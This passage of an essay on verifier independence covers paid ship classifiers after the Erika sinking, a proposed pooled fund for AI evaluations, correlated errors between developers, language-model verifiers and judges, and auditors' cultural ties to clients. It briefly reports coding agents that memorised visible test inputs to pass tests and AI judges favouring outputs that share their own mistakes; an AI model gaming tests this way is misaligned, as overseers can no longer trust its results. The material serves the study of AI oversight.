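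Some of the evidence also counts against the idea that clients simply bought leniency. In August 1999 RINA found serious failings at the ship's manager, which had paid for its own safety audits, and advised Malta, the flag state, to suspend the company's certificate. Malta did not act on the advice.

Inspectors whom the owner did not pay also missed the danger. Oil companies' own inspectors boarded the ship seven times in its last year or so, and port authorities inspected it at least once a year. None of them examined the structure inside the ballast tanks, largely because the ship was usually loading or unloading when they came. BP did refuse to approve the ship until the owner corrected other deficiencies. Its inspectors may have been stricter about what they could see because the owner did not pay them, but they could not report corrosion in tanks they had not entered. A French court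 later found that the oil company Total would have discovered the ship's weaknesses if it had followed its own inspection procedures, according to a case summary in the CML CMI Database.

The courts were harder on RINA than the commission had been. In January 2008 a criminal court in Paris convicted RINA, Total, the owner's representative and the head of the management company of causing pollution. France's summary in IOPC Funds' *Sinistres dont le Fonds de 1992 a eu à connaître* (2008) reports that the court named general corrosion as one cause of the sinking and imposed the maximum fines. IOPC Funds, which compensate victims of tanker spills, later recorded that the four were also jointly liable for €192.8 million in damages. The Paris appeal court confirmed the convictions in 2010. According to the law firm Blank Rome's *Erika Process*, the court found that RINA's inspector knew of the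 ship's poor condition.

RINA gave a different account. Its internal investigation, reported in MarineLink's *RINA Report Deflects Sole Blame In Ship's Loss*, attributed the *Erika*'s loss to an initial crack below the waterline that others misjudged and mishandled for 18 hours. RINA believed it had acted correctly, but MarineLink also reported that it had not gathered information on the *Erika*'s eight sister ships, all of which had had structural problems.

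In this case, a classifier paid by the owner gave a dangerous ship its highest class. Showing that the payment was the reason would require a comparison, such as with surveys of similar ships by surveyors whom the owners neither chose nor paid. Such a comparison exists for pollution in Gujarat, but nobody appears to have made one for ships.

### Reputation and liability

Defenders of the system argue that a classification society has more to lose than one client. Insurers, charterers and ports rely on its certificates, and an owner gains little from a certificate that nobody trusts. A society that passes bad ships should therefore lose its good clients. If a ship sinks, the society may also have to pay for the damage.

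This argument has some merit. Duflo and colleagues think that reputation works better in concentrated markets, and classification is far more concentrated than pollution auditing in Gujarat was. Even in Gujarat, they found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. But they also note that reporting did not stay reliable without regulation in very concentrated US markets, such as those for credit ratings and company audits. RINA stayed in business after the *Erika* sank and now has revenue of about €1 billion a year.

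Reputation also depends on people discovering mistakes. Most badly surveyed ships don't sink, and when one does, people may blame the owner, the crew or the weather instead of the surveyor. But each client knows immediately whether the surveyor was strict.

Liability has the same weakness. ITIC's *Erika* (2024), an insurer's summary of the case, reports that experts appointed by the French courts thought RINA should have detected the corrosion in 1999. RINA paid €35.8 million, about 7% of the roughly €500 million in total damages. If a lenient survey adds a one-in-ten-thousand chance of such a payment, its expected cost is about €3,600, which a classifier could easily recover by keeping the client. Payment also came more than a decade after the accident, and other courts have treated classifiers more favourably. In 1995 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a classifier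 owed no duty of care to the owners of cargo lost in a ship it had passed after repairs.

Liability probably deters gross negligence, and the *Erika* judgments made the threat more credible. Liability is still a poor substitute for removing the reward for leniency, because a surveyor can give a client the benefit of the doubt many times without any of the ships sinking.

### Who pays AI evaluators now

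Kalkar and colleagues describe an AI market in which the leading developers either invite outside evaluators or commission and pay them, so the developer chooses the evaluator either way. They compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that didn't get the top rating for its securities from one agency could go to another.

Two studies of ratings cited by Duflo and colleagues give the comparison some support. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's surveillance team judged complex securities more accurately than its team closer to the business. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

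AI developers can also reward evaluators with access to their models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviews research showing that outsiders who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Even when an evaluator takes no fee, as was the case with METR at Anthropic, its reputation, future grants and ability to recruit may depend on being allowed back.

Evaluators could depend less on any one developer by finding other customers. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that a firm could more easily stay within a limit on financial dependence if it also audited other AI companies or did other kinds of work. This is sensible as long as the firm doesn't sell that other work to the developer it audits.

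Requiring developers by law to obtain audits would increase demand for evaluators without making them more independent. Gujarat's plants were required to obtain audits too, and they bought the cheapest reports they could.

### A pooled fund for AI evaluation

In November 2026 Kalkar and colleagues proposed that AI companies pay for evaluations but neither choose the evaluators nor control the money. They argued that companies should pay because they create the risks, profit from the products and know the most about them.

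A law would require companies to pay fees in advance into a common fund. Fees would depend on the expected amount and difficulty of the work, with a sliding scale so that smaller firms pay less. A separate administrator would collect and spend the money, a public body would approve the budget and fees, and outside accountants would audit the fund every year. Neither companies nor evaluators would help govern the fund.

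Besides paying for evaluations, the fund would hold a protected reserve for repeating tests and investigating incidents. Neither the companies nor the original evaluators could block its use. The fund would also pay for shared methods, new evaluators, public reporting and administration.

A committee whose members serve fixed terms and follow conflict-of-interest rules would assign work by inviting evaluators to submit plans. It would first judge the evaluators' expertise, security and staffing, then compare prices only among plans that met the requirements. If several evaluators qualified, it could rotate the work or hold a competition. A company could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a necessary qualification, but could not choose the replacement.

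Evaluators would be paid in stages, provided that qualified people did the work and followed the approved plan. They would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. Not rewarding extra failures would prevent evaluators from padding reports with trivial faults, but it would also give them no financial reason to look harder than the plan requires.

Similar arrangements exist elsewhere. In the United States, public companies must fund the board that oversees their auditors, and drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of new medicines since 1992. Voluntary funds are less secure. Meta put $130 million into a trust for the Oversight Board, which reviews its content decisions, and no one can end a member's contract early without the trustees' consent. But the board still depends on Meta to top up the trust.

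### The fund compared with Gujarat

| | Gujarat's old rules | Gujarat's new rules | Proposed AI fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of verifier | By the plant | Random | By a committee, through competition or rotation |
| Source of money | The plant | Research funds | Compulsory fees from companies |
| Size of fee | Negotiated, often below cost | Fixed, above average cost | Set through bids, after a check on quality |
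| Checks on the verifier | Few | Repeat readings for a random fifth | Reviews of random, high-stakes and disputed cases, with some repeat tests |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Bonus in the second year | Better chance of future work |

The fund would stop the company from choosing and paying its verifier, as the Gujarat reform did. But the researchers in Gujarat raised the money themselves, so their experiment did not test how well a regulator could collect fees from reluctant companies.

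Bidding is riskier than a fixed fee. Evaluators who need work may promise more than they can do for the price and then skimp, as Gujarat's auditors did. Kalkar and colleagues partly guard against this by checking quality before price and considering past performance in later assignments. A published minimum fee for each type of evaluation would bring the proposal closer to the arrangement that worked.

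The bigger difference is in the repeat checks. In Gujarat, someone repeated measurements at random. The AI fund would review some evaluations at random, but would pay to repeat tests only when documented risks or problems with the evidence called for it. A report with no obvious problems might never trigger a repeat test, and Gujarat's false reports looked like this because their readings were close enough to the limit to seem ordinary. The fund should probably repeat some evaluations at random as well.

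Repeating an AI evaluation is harder than taking another water sample. Two competent teams may disagree for good reasons, or agree because they used the same flawed test, so a bonus for agreement could reward conformity. Rahman describes an alternative in a theoretical paper that Duflo and colleagues cite, in which whoever hires the inspector secretly changes something at random and sees whether the inspector reports it. An AI developer could supply a version of its model with a planted flaw, known only to the administrator and a few engineers, and the fund could reward evaluators who found it.

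Better evidence may also change little unless someone acts on it. Under the proposal, evaluators would supply findings, and regulators, courts and insurers would decide what to do about them. Accurate audits posed little threat to Gujarat's moderately polluting plants, and those plants barely changed. An AI company may respond similarly to an accurate report of a moderate risk.

### Costs and objections

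Repeating randomly chosen evaluations would be expensive. METR's recent work at Anthropic took roughly 27 person-weeks, so repeating one such evaluation in five would add more than five person-weeks per evaluation on average. The second team would also need access to the same secrets, and companies could reasonably object that each additional team increases the risk of a leak. The fund might start by repeating only selected tests, which would cost less and require sharing fewer secrets.

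Central assignment also works best when many verifiers can do the job. Gujarat had more willing auditors than the experiment needed. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* reviews research that describes AI evaluation as a fragmented field concentrated in well-resourced places. If only two organisations can test a model for a particular danger, a committee has little choice between verifiers, and both will know they are hard to replace. The money for new evaluators would help, but training them takes time.

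Frequent rotation wastes knowledge, because an evaluator may spend weeks learning how a laboratory works. For complicated audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year. A fixed term of perhaps three years would keep most of that knowledge, and the evaluator would not have to compete for the laboratory's favour if the laboratory could neither shorten nor extend the term.

A single fund would create a new tie, because every evaluator would depend on its administrator. A government that wanted a favourable finding, or an unfavourable one about a company it disliked, would need to pressure only one institution. Kalkar and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest that it may be wise to insulate the body that approves evaluators from political interference. They also acknowledge that many of the institutions their plan requires don't yet exist. Several funds with separate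 boards would be harder to capture, but if companies could choose among them, they would soon be seeking out the most lenient again.

Even without a law, companies could let a second evaluator, chosen at random from an agreed list, repeat part of each commissioned evaluation and publish any disagreement. Duflo and colleagues would expect only a weak effect while companies still chose the first evaluator, because evaluators with a reputation for leniency would still attract work. But they also found, tentatively, that auditors under the old rules became more accurate after a recent check, which suggests that repeat checks are worth trying.

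## Technological ties: shared tools, data and models

A surveyor whom the maker neither chose nor pays may still test the ferry on the maker's simulator. Suppose the simulator shows canoes sitting slightly higher in the water than real ones do. The ferry detects all the simulated canoes, and the surveyor honestly reports a clean result, but the ferry later fails to detect a real canoe in low sun. The maker's engineers had missed the weakness because they used the same simulator, so the surveyor's week of testing mostly repeated their work.

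A shared compiler, which translates source code into processor instructions, can put the same fault into two products. If it mistranslates the comparison that decides whether an object is closer than 20 metres, both the ferry's software and the monitor's will contain the error. Reading the source code of either program won't reveal the fault, because the compiler introduces it during translation. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, include compiler defects among the causes of software faults. They also point out that an identical copy of a component is no guarantee against a design fault, because the copy has the same fault.

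Shared data can introduce the same error into the system, its monitor and the test. Suppose a labelling firm marked low canoes in glare as logs. A classifier and a monitor trained on those pictures would both identify such canoes as logs, and a test that used the same labels as its answer key would score both as correct. Developers who are short of data sometimes use cross-validation, which uses each record for both training and testing, in different rounds. Haugen warns that this leaves no independent test data.

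An AI model can also lead developer and verifier to the same mistake when both use it to read the requirements. If the model interprets "obstacle" as a fixed object, one agent running on it may write software that ignores moving canoes, and another may write tests without any.

### How often both miss the same case

People who add a second check often estimate how many errors will get past it by multiplying the two error rates together. If the developer and the verifier each get one case in 200 wrong, the estimate is that both will be wrong on one case in 40,000. This is correct only if the verifier is no more likely than usual to err on the cases that the developer gets wrong.

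Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out what happens when some cases are harder than others. They imagined a whole population of programmers and asked what share of them would write a program that fails on a given case. For a verifier the idea is much the same. Let x be a case, such as a canoe at dusk in light rain, and let d(x) and v(x) be the chances that the developer and the verifier err on it. If their errors on that particular case have nothing to do with each other, the chance that both err is d(x) times v(x). Averaging over all cases, weighted by how often each occurs, gives:

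P(both err) = E[d × v] = E[d] × E[v] + Cov(d, v)

E is the average, so the first term is the product of the two error rates. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if cases that are hard for the developer also tend to be hard for the verifier, and negative if they tend to be easy for the verifier.

Suppose the developer and the verifier each err half the time on the same 1% of cases and never elsewhere. Each has an overall error rate of 0.5%, so multiplication predicts that both will err on 0.0025% of cases. But they err together on a quarter of the hard cases, which is 0.25% of all cases, a hundred times the prediction. Multiplication also implies that the verifier will catch 99.5% of the developer's errors, when it will catch only half. If their hard cases didn't overlap, they would never err together, and the verifier would catch all of the developer's errors.

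In Eckhardt and Lee's model, both programs come from the same population, so d and v are the same function and the covariance becomes a variance. A variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every case is equally hard. Because some cases are harder than others, programs from two teams who never meet should still be expected to fail together more often than the product of their failure rates would imply.

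In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to teams that use different methods. These teams may find different cases hard, so the covariance can fall below zero, and the pair then fails together less often than multiplying their separate failure probabilities predicts. Even if the covariance doesn't fall below zero, the original result for a single population is the worst case, according to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*.

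That reassurance depends on the developer's and the verifier's errors being unrelated on any particular case, and a shared tool can break this condition. Suppose that on the hard 1% of cases both accept without checking the output of one program, which is wrong half the time. They then err on exactly the same cases.

| How the errors fall, if each party errs on 0.5% of cases | Cases per million on which both err |
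|---|---|
| All cases are equally hard | 25 |
| Both err half the time on the same 1% of cases | 2,500 |
| Each errs half the time on a different 1% of cases | 0 |
| A shared tool decides the answer for both on the same 1% of cases | 5,000 |

The verifier has the same error rate in every row, but in the last row it catches none of the developer's errors. A verifier's own accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much it adds to the developer's work.

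The formula is less useful for calculating a figure for a real ferry, because nobody knows d(x) and v(x) for every canoe, light and sea state. Eckhardt and Lee acknowledged that there was little evidence about which values to expect. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independent failure at the very high reliability that life-critical software needs.

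### Reading the code or running it

The covariance is easier to estimate for a small set of known faults. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) uses data from an experiment on railway signalling. Psychologists trained one group of students to check programs by reading the code and another to test programs by running them. They gave both groups two programs, each with eight planted faults of kinds found in real signalling work. The data cover 27 checkers and 36 testers.

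The groups had quite different weaknesses. In the second program, 94% of testers but only 15% of checkers missed one fault, while 81% of checkers but only 28% of testers missed another. The researchers used figures like these to calculate what share of the faults two checks would miss.

| Faults still undetected | Two people read the code | Two people run tests | One of each | One of each, by multiplication |
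|---|---|---|---|---|
| First program | 23.5% | 28.2% | 19.9% | 19.4% |
| Second program | 25.3% | 32.9% | 17.9% | 21.7% |

A mixed pair of one tester and one checker did best on both programs, even though testers did worse than checkers on average. On the first program, the covariance between their failures was slightly positive, but the mixed pair still did better than two checkers. On the second, the covariance was negative, so the mixed pair did better than multiplying their individual failure rates would predict.

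The small difference between 19.9% and 19.4% means little, because the figures were calculated from people who worked separately and each program had only eight faults. But the calculations support spending the next unit of effort on a different method rather than repeating the last one, a rule the researchers also proved for methods of equal strength. An owner who has paid for a week on the simulator would probably learn more from a week of reading the code than from another week of simulation.

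### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

The best-known experiment on coincident failure examined N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. Some engineers also proposed it as an inexpensive way to test programs. They would run two versions on a great many inputs and treat agreement as proof that the answer was right, so each version would verify the other.

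Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), had 27 students each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Nine students were at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have removed the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

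Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed on less than 1% of cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 125 that their individual failure rates would imply if failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. The test statistic was 100.5, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. Both comparisons give the same answer in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make the cosine comparison wrong when the angles are nearly equal. Knight and Leveson attribute the mistake to a poor grasp of numerical analysis. A shared tool may have made the error worse, because the researchers supplied a comparison function that every programmer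 had to use and that limited precision further.

Searching for identical mistakes can overstate or understate how often programs fail together. The cosine fault made each of the four programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made two or more fail on the same case only eight times. Other programs failed together because of faults that appeared unrelated, sometimes in quite different parts of the code.

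The experiment also shows that a second opinion with correlated errors can still be valuable. A single program failed on about 0.07% of cases on average. A majority vote among three removed most of these failures, lowering the rate to about 0.004%, though the rate would have been closer to 0.0001% if the programs had failed independently.

### The dispute over the experiment

The experiment annoyed advocates of N-version programming, particularly Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and some of his former students. Nearly five years after the first results, Knight and Leveson quoted the critics' objections and answered them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

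The critics argued that the students had followed a casual process, with too few tests, a short specification and no proper rules for communication. They said a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited a UCLA experiment with different results, in which six teams removed 82 faults before their programs were accepted and only one pair of faults was identical.

Knight and Leveson replied that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The 200 tests were only an entry requirement for the experiment, since the students had already tested their own work. The UCLA experiment had counted identical faults and had not tested whether failures were independent. Its 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms in detail, which left the teams less room to differ. Knight and Leveson's short specification described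 only what the program had to do.

They could also cite a confirming experiment by a group led by Eckhardt at NASA. The group tested 20 programs from four universities, written by a method close to the one at UCLA, and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. One of the critics, John Kelly, had taken part in the experiment.

The reply is convincing on whether independence held. The critics had a stronger case about scale, since the programs had at most about a thousand lines and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Nobody can infer from this experiment how strongly failures would coincide in a large industrial system. Knight and Leveson had limited their conclusion to the problem they studied. They objected to relying on N-version programming where lives were at stake before anyone had measured how well it worked, but they did not claim that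 it was useless.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Cost used to discourage people from writing several versions of a program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made programs much cheaper to produce, and that people have begun to experiment with many versions again. The same models also make verifiers cheap, so it matters how often two models go wrong together.

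Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did accurate models from different companies.

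Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and a few "wrong" answers may be right if the answer key is mistaken. The figures also leave out how often two models err on the same question. Still, the same wrong answer from both models is more dangerous for a verifier than two different wrong answers, which would at least show that something is wrong.

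Forecasts appear to show even closer agreement. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events, and suggests overlapping training data as one cause. But forecasters can have correlated errors without sharing a blind spot, because their errors depend on the same outcomes. If two sensible forecasters both give an event a 50% chance, their errors will be identical whether or not it happens.

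#### When a model judges its own work

A model that judges other models may favour its own outputs. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) cites 2024 work by Panickssery and colleagues that found such a preference. Kim and colleagues found a related effect across models from the same company when they used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

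An AI verifier can approve a wrong answer because it makes the same error as the answer's author, even if it has no information about who the author is and no preference for familiar phrasing. Hiding the author's identity from the verifier is therefore sensible but may not achieve much.

#### Does a different family of models help?

Many people who use one model to check another choose models from different families to avoid shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested this approach with 15 open-weight models from five families. They had each pair of models judge whether the same claims were true and counted how often both accepted a false one. For part of the study, they used probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity instead of its written answer.

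With one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models came from different families.

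The formula helps explain this. Correlation accounted for only about half of the joint errors, and the other half came from the models' individual error rates. A verifier from another model family may make errors that are less correlated but more frequent. Gorbett and colleagues studied short true-or-false claims, and warn that errors may be more correlated when one model judges text that another wrote.

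Adding judges also helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues cite Kohli (2026), who found that a panel of nine leading models provides only about two votes' worth of independent information.

They also offer an easy way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. A verifier can ask both models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error, because the two answers contradict each other. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, this method revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in their written answers. It misses the rest because a model that gets both questions wrong still gives consistent answers.

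### A verifier on the same model and one from another provider

Ghanem argues that verifiers who license the developer's AI model also inherit its blind spots, which suggests that a verifier on a different model would do better. Sion and April tested this in October 2026 by adding a verifier from another provider in the trial with 46 planted faults. The builder and one verifier ran on Claude Sonnet 5.5, and the other verifier ran on GPT-5.5.

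| Share of planted faults caught | Builder's own tests | Verifier on the same model | Verifier from another provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and payments | 77.1% | 92.9% | 72.9% |
| Room booking | 84.7% | 100.0% | 91.8% |
| Equipment loans | 93.3% | 93.3% | 90.7% |
| All three services | 85.1% | 95.4% | 85.1% |

To check whether chance could explain the differences, Sion and April compared two sets of tests at a time on each fault, using averages over five runs and ignoring ties. If neither set were better, each remaining fault would be equally likely to favour either one. The verifier on the same model beat the builder's tests on 11 faults and lost on one. A gap at least this large would arise by chance with a probability of about 0.006. The same verifier also beat the verifier from the other provider on 13 faults and lost on none, for which the probability is 0.0005 after correction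 for making two comparisons.

These probabilities make luck an unlikely explanation, but they don't establish that the provider was the reason. Sion and April acknowledge that, with one model from each provider, they cannot separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of using one less capable at this task. The second verifier also used far fewer tokens (the units in which models read and write text), about 70,000 per service and run compared with 126,000. Providers may count tokens differently, but the second verifier could also have done less work.

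The researchers' test harness, the program that runs the tests, mistakenly called every test without inputs. Tests designed to run repeatedly on different inputs therefore crashed on every program, including correct ones. These crashes accounted for 282 of the 323 verifier tests that Sion and April had counted as invalid. When they ran these tests properly, the verifier that used the builder's model still did better than the builder on 11 faults and worse on none. It also did better than the other verifier on 10 faults and worse on none.

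A more serious limitation is that the builder never wrote a faulty program, so the experiment could not measure whether a model that misreads a requirement when writing the code misreads it again when testing. This repeated error is what people who worry about shared models fear most. The equipment service does provide slight evidence of a shared gap in testing, because the builder's tests and those of the verifier using the same model missed the same planted fault in all five runs.

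The equal totals of 85.1% also mask a difference. On the booking service, the builder's tests missed a planted fault 13 times over the five runs. The figures imply that the verifier from the other provider caught at least six of these, while the verifier on the same model caught all 13. An owner who wants a verifier to complement the developer's tests should choose it by how many of the developer's misses it catches, not by its total.

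The trial hardly tested the situation where shared errors would matter, so it is weak evidence against using different models and doesn't contradict Kim and colleagues.

### Separate tools and what they cost

Verifiers can avoid many shared faults by using their own tools. A surveyor with a separate simulator may notice that the ferry detects canoes in one simulator and misses them in the other. Someone then has to find out which simulator is wrong, and this work is a large part of the cost of using separate tools. Separate simulators may also still share faults. If the surveyor's simulator uses the maker's description of how the ferry turns and stops, an error in that description will affect both.

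Littlewood, Popov and Strigini describe the extra work of writing several versions of the same software. Teams have to repeat the coding for each version, and the people who write the requirements need to take more care, since any ambiguity will make correct versions disagree. Comparing the versions automatically can save some testing. Airbus used more than one version of the flight software on each of the A320, A330 and A340. Boeing decided against this for the 777 because it would have had to restrict communication between software and system engineers, and it valued that communication as a defence against errors in the requirements. Both companies used more than one type of processor.

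Boeing's reason applies to verifiers too. Keeping the surveyor away from the maker's engineers may reduce shared mistakes, but it also makes the surveyor more likely to misunderstand what the ferry is for. If the requirement is wrong, several separate programs can all meet it and produce matching results.

When a second tool is too expensive, a verifier can run the same tool on slightly different inputs. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini report how this worked when Ammann and Knight tried it with the programs from the 1986 experiment. When a program failed, they reran it on a slightly altered case, and the chance of a second failure ranged from zero to 99%, depending on the fault. The method costs very little, but it is unreliable because a change such as moving a simulated canoe half a metre would expose some faults almost every time and others hardly ever.

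### Qualifying a shared tool

The National Research Council asks verifiers to run extra tests on any compiler, simulator or test platform they share with the developer. Engineers call this qualifying the tool.

To qualify the maker's simulator, the surveyor needs correct answers that don't come from the simulator. People can paddle a real canoe past the ferry's sensors, and the surveyor can compare the readings with the simulated ones. The surveyor can also load a deliberately faulty version of the ferry's software, known to ignore canoes, and check that the simulator reports a collision. If it reports a pass, its earlier passes are very weak evidence. The surveyor should repeat these checks when the maker updates the simulator.

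Sion and April's harness shows why even simple tools need this. The defect came to light only when the builder replied that the failing tests were crashing for lack of inputs. Running the harness once on a test that needed inputs and was certain to pass would have revealed it sooner. The defect caused false alarms, which people tend to investigate. A defect that made the harness wrongly pass every such test would have been harder to notice.

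Qualification becomes expensive if the tool has to be very reliable. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini give figures for systems that respond to separate demands. To be 99% confident that such a system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, testers need to see about 4,600 realistic demands in a row without a failure. For once in 10,000, they need about 46,000. Engineers completed a test of this kind for the safety software at the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain. By the same arithmetic, a surveyor would need about 4,600 encounters at sea, all matching the simulator, to be 99% confident that it is wrong no more than once in 1,000 encounters. No ferry project is likely to pay for this, so surveyors will have to concentrate on the situations where an error would do the most harm, and accept that they know less about the rest.

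For an AI model the task is even harder, because there is no agreed list of the situations it should handle. A verifier can at least plant the kinds of fault that matter and count how many the model finds, as Sion and April did. The result applies to that version and those kinds of fault, and the provider may replace the model a few months later.

### Withholding the tests

Tests also become a shared tool when the developer can see them. A maker who knows that the surveyor always sends a red canoe from the left at noon can tune the ferry to detect that canoe, perhaps without meaning to. Sion and April cite a similar case, a study by Zhao and colleagues in which leading coding agents passed nearly all the tests they could see but failed hidden ones. Some of the agents had written programs that memorised the test inputs.

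In their own trial, Sion and April therefore kept the verifier's tests from the builder. When a test failed, the builder received the input that had caused the failure, a description of what the program had done and the requirement it had broken, but not the test itself. The builder could then correct the program or reject the complaint.

Withholding tests from a developer makes it harder for the developer to show that a test is wrong, and wrong tests can block good software. With the faulty harness, the tests from the verifier on the same model would have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 cases. After the repair, they would still have done so in eight cases, mostly because some tests required behaviour that the specification had left open. The tests from the other provider's verifier would have blocked none, an advantage that the detection figures do not reflect. Sion and April recommend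 that a person see the disputed tests and make the final decision.

Keeping tests secret also becomes less effective over time. Each reported failure reveals one test case, and after several rounds of verification the developer will have a fair idea of what the verifier tends to test, so someone has to keep paying for new tests. If an AI agent running on the developer's model writes those tests, the developer may already have thought of most of them without seeing any.

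## Cultural and educational ties: shared habits, training and schooling

A verifier with its own employer, income and tools can still see a ferry much as its maker does. The surveyors who never thought of testing with canoes had a cultural tie to the maker's engineers. They came from the same offshore trade and shared the engineers' sense of what is normal, risky or worth reporting.

People with an educational tie share the same methods and the same gaps in them, and sometimes a personal bond. If a surveyor and the maker's chief engineer took the same course in obstacle detection, both may trust a technique that works badly in low sun. If they also became friends there, the surveyor may be slow to believe that the engineer has made a careless mistake.

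Cultural and educational ties often occur together because schools teach norms along with methods, but the two need different remedies. A surveyor can learn a second technique in a week, whereas people rarely seek training to correct a habit that everyone around them shares.

### How norms get into a report

Norms affect what a verifier tests, how it interprets the results and what it reports. Suppose a surveyor accustomed to supply ships is testing a ferry. Crews on supply ships treat small objects in the water as debris, so the surveyor plans few tests with such objects. When the ferry passes four metres from a canoe, the surveyor records the distance as normal, because supply ships often pass that close to buoys. When the ferry's display freezes for a second, the surveyor leaves it out of the report, because displays on supply ships always freeze. Each decision feels like professional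 judgement, and a colleague from the same trade would agree with it.

In its Shuttle review, the National Research Council warned that sharing a corporate culture with developers leaves internal verifiers open to errors of omission. Embedded verifiers also use the developers' checklists, so both groups will probably miss any item the checklists leave out. Unlike a verifier under peer pressure, who knows there is something to report, one who shares the developers' norms may never notice the problem.

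These remarks are the judgement of an expert committee, which did not count the errors that internal and outside verifiers missed. They also concern verifiers who worked for the developer, so the Shuttle review cannot separate the effect of culture from the effect of the reporting line.

### Auditors who identify with their clients

Company auditors are more useful for studying culture because they work for separate firms. Clients pay nearly all of them, so payment doesn't explain why some give way more readily than others.

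*Auditors' Identification with Their Clients and Its Effect on Auditors' Objectivity* (Bamber and Iyer, 2007) measured how strongly 252 practising auditors identified with, or felt attached to, a client. Auditors who identified more strongly were more likely to accept the client's preferred accounting treatment. More experienced auditors, and those who identified strongly with their profession, were less likely to accept it. Bamber and Iyer also point out that auditors can't simply avoid familiarity, because they need to know a client well to plan a good audit.

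In Sweden, Svanberg and Öhman (2015) found much the same among 141 auditors from outside the four largest accounting firms. Auditors who identified more with clients were also more likely to do things that lower audit quality. But the Swedish results differ on the remedy. *Påverkar en identifiering med klienterna revisorers oberoende?*, a summary for Swedish readers (Öhman and Svanberg, 2015), reports that identifying with the profession's core values did not seem to counteract the effect. Bauer's thesis, *The Effects of Situated Client Identity and Professional Identity Salience on Auditor Judgments*, offers a possible reason based on social identity theory. A strong professional identity helps only when it is at the front of the auditor's mind, and it may not be after a month in the client's offices.

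These measurements are based on what auditors reported about themselves. They show that identifying with a client is correlated with giving way to it, but not which came first. An auditor may warm to a client after finding its accounts in good order for several years. Giving way is also not always an error, because the client's preferred treatment is sometimes the right one.

### Regulators who adopt an industry's outlook

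Identifying with an industry may influence even people it does not pay. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, asks why US bank regulators so often sided with banks in the two decades before the 2007–2009 crisis. Bribes and hopes of a better-paid job explain at most part of this, since many officials seem to have sincerely believed that free financial markets were good for the public. Kwak uses "cultural capture" to mean influence that works through shared, unstated ideas about the world and can have the same results as bribery.

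He describes this influence as working through identity, status and relationships. An official who meets a bank's lawyer may recognise a graduate of the same law school, notice that she earns several times as much, and know her because their children attend the same school. Each of these makes the official more inclined to believe the lawyer's argument, whatever its merits. The effect should be strongest on technical questions, where the official cannot easily judge the argument.

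Psychologists and economists have measured all three channels, though not among regulators. In studies that Kwak cites, trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than others, although the army had formed the platoons at random. Players in a bargaining game offered more money to people labelled as stars after a trivia quiz, although those labels were effectively random too. A supermarket cashier's speed depended on the speed of the colleagues who stood behind her and could watch her work. We can reasonably expect bank regulators to behave in similar ways, but these experiments don't show how many decisions about banks would have gone differently without these influences.

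Kwak's evidence about regulators themselves is mostly anecdotal. In 2010, staff from a new consumer protection agency visited a large bank, where an executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," but worked for the bank's main regulator, which stationed staff on the premises. Identification can also work against an industry. Kwak suggests that people often join an environmental regulator because they want to protect the environment from industrial companies.

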